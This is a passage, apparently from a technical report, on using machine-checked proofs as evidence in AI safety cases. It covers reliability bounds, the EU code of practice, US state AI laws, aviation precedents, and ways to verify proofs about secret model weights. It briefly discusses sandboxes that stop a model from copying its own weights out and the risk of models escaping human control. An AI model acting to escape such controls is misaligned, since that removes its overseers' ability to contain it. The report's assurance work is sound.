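Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a different multiplication is valid. Let *a* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and *b* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. They conservatively assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't change from one occasion to the next, so if *a* and *b* are known, a failure of the complex channel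 doesn't change the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The probability that the system fails is then at most *a* × *b*.

In practice, assessors have to estimate *a* and *b*, and one mistake could spoil both estimates. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes and assume that the system always fails if one is present:

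probability of failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*

They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, one in 1,000 for *a* and one in 100 for *b*. The product of *a* and *b* is also one in 100,000, so the total is about two in 100,000. If better tests and proofs reduced *a* and *b* to one in 10,000 each, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of *C*.

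The method has several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to keep the system safe by itself, with as little shared machinery as possible.
- Tests of the complex channel must use situations as they occur in real operation, and the testers must be able to tell reliably whether each result is right.
- The final checks of the simple channel must find no faults. A single fault destroys the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.
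- *C* must be large enough to cover everything that could undermine both channels.

The filter and the gateway form such a pair, since an unwanted payment has to get past both. With 8 percent for the filter, a 1 percent chance that the gateway is imperfect and 0.1 percent for common causes, the probability that a payment request leads to an unwanted payment is at most about 0.18 percent. More than half of this comes from the common causes. For example, both proofs might use a definition of payment that omits standing orders, or rely on the same faulty checker. The bank would gain more by having separate people write the two definitions than by improving either proof.

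Choosing *b* is the hardest part. Littlewood and Rushby admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing it, though they considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. Rushby had earlier proposed allowing about one in 10,000, most of it for errors in the formal statements and gaps in what the proof covers, and only one in 100,000 for an unsound prover.

Most later evidence agrees with Rushby's ranking of concerns, but the values now look optimistic. In 2009 Rushby knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had come into wider use. The false Collatz disproof of 2026 and the many wrong statements in AI provers' benchmarks are reasons for more caution. For a new proof written by AI, a value of one in 100 seems easier to defend than one in 10,000.

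### The dispute over numerical confidence

Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 of these methods by changing the inventors' own examples. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, every method could give implausible results. Critics also object that a number looks more precise than the judgement behind it. They can point to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low.

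Defenders of numbers reply that words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers heard that the plan had a "fair chance" and understood the phrase differently. Numbers also help a company compare options, such as spending a limited budget on more tests or on a better proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby had to abandon part of their earlier method because deleting a branch of the argument raised the calculated confidence. If the bank deleted the sub-claim about real requests, its bound would improve from 8 to 3 percent even though the filter hadn't changed. They respond that reviewers should first check that the argument is logically complete, which would expose the missing branch, then investigate the defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. By their own assessment, their 2025 method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

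As the critics say, a single figure for a large safety case means little because it combines dozens of guesses. Their objection is weaker for a short calculation like the filter's, where a reader can see and question each term. The 5 percent would still matter more than the 2 percent even if the safety team's 1 percent were far off. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values in their 2024 method and used them mainly for comparisons.

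### Proofs in published AI safety cases

Proof is a recognised form of evidence in reviews of AI safety cases, but it plays a small role in the cases themselves. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in the literature into seven families: formal methods, mechanistic (how a model works inside), empirical, comparative, expert-driven, operational and model-based.

Lee and colleagues also explain why AI is poorly suited to traditional safety arguments, which build up from well-understood components. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour depends on prompts, tools and the surrounding product. Lee and colleagues see the field moving from arguments about components to arguments about how the model, its tools and its governance interact. A proof about one component can still be useful in such an argument, but it will rarely be the main support.

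No published safety case for a frontier AI system appears to rest its top claim on a machine-checked proof. Feakins and colleagues describe a literature made up largely of "sketches" and "templates", which use evaluations to argue that a finished model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would contain it. The closest precedents for a case built around a proof come from conventional software, such as the Swift's autopilot.

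Feakins and colleagues contrast this focus on the finished model with the approach taken for aircraft engines. They argue that engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. A proof about the bank's gateway would be evidence of the kind they find missing, because it would show that the design decision to block every payment order from the assistant has the intended effect.

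## Submitting the certificate to an auditor or regulator

The bank can choose who reviews its certificates, such as an outside auditor or its financial regulator. Companies that train the largest AI models have less choice. As of the end of 2026, EU and Californian rules require them to document how they manage serious risks, and New York and Illinois will follow. None of these rules requires a machine-checked proof, but a developer could include one in the required documents.

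### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code describes one way to fulfil them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also show compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

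The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Before releasing such a model, the company sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

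This is close to a safety case, though the chapter never uses the term or mentions proof or interpretability. It comes closest in a list of possible safeguards, which includes "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour. The chapter doesn't define these guarantees, so a theorem could qualify, but perhaps a statistical estimate could too.

Proofs about ordinary software fit into the code of practice more easily. The chapter lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights to the outside. A developer whose sandbox ran on a verified seL4 configuration could cite the kernel's proofs as evidence for this safeguard, along with an argument for everything the proofs leave out. The developer would still need independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model was about as safe as one already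 judged acceptable or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

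These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
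| Main government recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The California law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), uses the word "proof" only in a rule about the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. The amended New York law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't mention proof, interpretability or safety cases. But it lets the new office add reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more detailed evidence without passing another law.

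The framework and audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* don't mention machine-checkable certificates either. They do require risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A computer can read these summaries but can't check whether they are true, which it can do for a certificate.

Certificates could still matter in Illinois because of the yearly audit. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the act, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to run a model only behind a gateway with a checked proof, the auditor would have a reason to ask for the proof. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

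### What aviation regulators have examined

Aviation regulators have looked much more closely at proofs about machine learning. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, worked with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a project that investigated formal methods as evidence about machine learning, especially neural networks. The test case was estimating a component's remaining useful life, or how long it can stay in service before it fails. The estimate is a single number that engineers can compare with the history of real parts, so a correct estimate is far easier to specify than good advice from a chatbot.

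Cofer (2023), in slides about the ForMuLA project, calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for some key certification objectives. One subject of these objectives is robustness, including how a system responds to inputs near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Cofer compares these inputs with the abnormal inputs that developers test under DO-178C. The slides aren't a neutral assessment, since they list making Collins a technology leader among the project's goals. But EASA, on the page for a later project called MLEAP, also describes ForMuLA's methods as an efficient way to meet its objectives.

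MLEAP covered harder tasks: transcribing air traffic control messages, keeping drones from colliding and inspecting aircraft from images. According to EASA, it studied whether data are representative, whether a model will work on new data and whether it is robust. A proof about a network can help with robustness but can't show that the training data resemble real flights.

EASA was still writing its rules for AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper, EASA argues that the effort spent on evidence should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

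Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about assuring machine learning in aircraft. Their example is a system that lines a plane up with the runway. Their approach uses the Overarching Properties, which concern whether a specification captures what people want, whether the product meets the specification, and whether anything extra in the product could do unacceptable harm. A proof would mainly help show that the product meets the specification.

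A developer can claim credit for meeting specific EASA objectives, as in the qualification of CompCert. The rules for frontier AI have no comparable list of objectives that a proof could meet. A developer can submit a certificate to the AI Office, but the code of practice doesn't say which test or evaluation it would replace.

### Checking a proof about secret weights

An auditor can check the bank's gateway proof with the code and the proof files, which the vendor can share under a confidentiality agreement. Checking a proof about a neural network also requires the network's weights. For a Max-of-K network, for example, the auditor has to run the bounding program on the weights. But anyone who copies a large model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers keep the weights secret. The state laws require developers to describe how they protect unreleased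 weights from theft.

The EU's code recommends giving evaluators suitable access to a model's activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output). An evaluator can use these to test an explanation of the network on examples, but normally needs the weights to recalculate a bound that covers every input.

The simplest solution is for the evaluator to work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.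 The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Redaction can weaken a certificate less than most evidence if the theorem statement contains no secrets. The developer can publish the statement and all its definitions, and the evaluator can confirm that the proof passed for the real weights. But if the developer redacts a definition, outsiders can't tell what the theorem means.

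Delays matter too, since a certificate may be out of date by the time the evaluator can report a problem. Under the EU's code, a company normally can't delay findings by more than 30 business days when they come from outside evaluators who monitor released models. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their copying and note-taking. An auditor there should ask to install independently obtained copies of the checkers, because a checker supplied by the developer might accept any certificate.

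#### Fingerprints and protected hardware

A developer can publish a hash of the weights. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it lets an evaluator state exactly which file the proof covers. A customer who only sends messages to the model can't check the hash, because nothing in a reply shows which weights produced it.

Protected hardware could fill this gap. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they loaded, a process called attestation. The developer could load the weights and the evaluator could load the checker, and only the result would come out. The chips that run the model for customers could also attest that they had loaded weights with the published hash. The EU's code already recommends such hardware, where appropriate, to protect weights from theft.

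The evaluator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys from some of these chips with a device attached to the computer's memory. Physical access is a particular problem because the developer, whose claims the evaluator is checking, usually controls the building. Keeping the machine at a neutral site would help.

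#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer proves that it has weights matching a published fingerprint and that a specific calculation on them gives the stated result, without revealing anything else about the weights.

Proofs for large models take a long time to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving a single run of a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run takes about a second, so the proof took hundreds of times as long. Proving may have become faster since, but a company answering millions of customers could probably prove only a small sample of its answers.

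Such a proof shows that a particular answer came from particular weights, not that the answer is safe. To establish a safety property, the developer would have to prove the output of a program like the bounding program. *FairProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for small networks by proving in zero knowledge that a network treats similar people alike. The cubic proof about a Max-of-4 network takes 34 million operations, far fewer than one run of the 13-billion-weight model, so its size shouldn't be an obstacle, but someone would still have to rewrite the bounding program in a suitable form. Nobody has a useful bounding program for a large language model.

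For now, it is probably most practical for an evaluator to run the checkers inside the company and publish the result with the hash. Developers can make this easier by keeping the secret part small. In the Max-of-K work, the general argument holds for any weights, so the developer could publish it for anyone to check and keep only the numerical run confidential.

### What to put in the package

Whoever receives the certificate needs more than a proof file. ANSSI and Inria's rules cover many of the technical items for Coq proofs, but an AI safety case also has to connect the proof to a particular model and use. A complete package has eight parts:

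1. The claim in plain words. One or two sentences should give the version, the use and the most important exclusion.
2. The formal statement, with every definition it uses, in a separate file from the proof.
3. The assumptions, each with a named owner. The owner should be someone who would notice if the assumption became false. The bank's network team, for example, should own the assumption that the assistant has no other route to the payment system, because the gateway's vendor can't see the bank's network.
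4. The verification boundary, as a list of components marked proved, assumed or unproved.
5. The checkers and their versions, with the exact commands, the expected running time and the memory required. The package should include copies of the software. The EU's code requires companies to keep some documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, by which time old versions may be hard to find.
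6. The identity of the model: hashes of the weights and the software around them, the number format and the hardware.
7. The evidence for the unproved parts, matched to the list of components so that a missing test is easy to spot.
8. The events that void the certificate, and what the company will do after each one.

The company has to repeat the check after a checker bug and repeat the proof after a change of weights. If customers start to write differently, it needs new data instead.

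Under the EU's code, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, it has to reassess the risks and update its report before releasing the change. A company that relies on a certificate should therefore allow time to repeat the proof before each release.

### A sample entry for the payment filter

Suppose the proof about the bank's filter is an interpretability proof. The supplier's account is that one part of the network detects an amount of money, another detects words such as "send" or "pay", and the filter flags messages that contain both. The bounding program uses this account to avoid running every message from the templates. The entry, with invented details, might read:

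| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Filter 3.1 catches at least 98 percent of payment requests drawn from the attached templates |
| Formal statement | The theorem `miss_rate_le_2_percent`, with the templates, their probabilities and all other definitions |
| Assumptions and owners | The text processing matches its formal description (supplier's software lead); rounding changes no decisions (supplier's hardware lead) |
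| Verification boundary | Proved: the network's decisions in exact arithmetic. Assumed: text processing and rounding. Unproved: the link to the payment page |
| Checkers | Lean's official kernel, nanoda and con-ron, with version numbers; one command, about 40 minutes, 64 gigabytes of memory |
| Model identity | Hashes of the weights and text-processing software, taken from the live machine on 1 December |
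| Other evidence | A sample of the bank's logs, tests of 300 requests outside the templates, and tests of the text processing, rounding and payment-page link |
| Voiding events | New weights, a new chip or software library, a relevant checker bug, or fewer than 95 percent of real requests fitting the templates |

The supplier's marketing department might summarise the result like this:

> We have proved how our filter recognises payment requests and that it catches 98 percent of them.

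An accurate version is longer:

> A machine-checked proof shows that filter 3.1 catches at least 98 percent of payment requests drawn from the attached templates, if the listed assumptions hold. The proof uses a partial explanation of how the filter works and does not show that this explanation is complete. In a sample of the bank's logs, 95 percent of real payment requests fitted the templates, and the proof does not cover the rest.

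According to the first version, the supplier proved its explanation, but the explanation only helped shorten the proof, and other parts of the network might also detect payment requests. The first version also leaves out the templates, although the guarantee for all real requests is only about 93 percent.

A summary like the first one could also cause legal trouble for a frontier developer. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer would find it hard to claim this exemption if its own package contained the accurate version.
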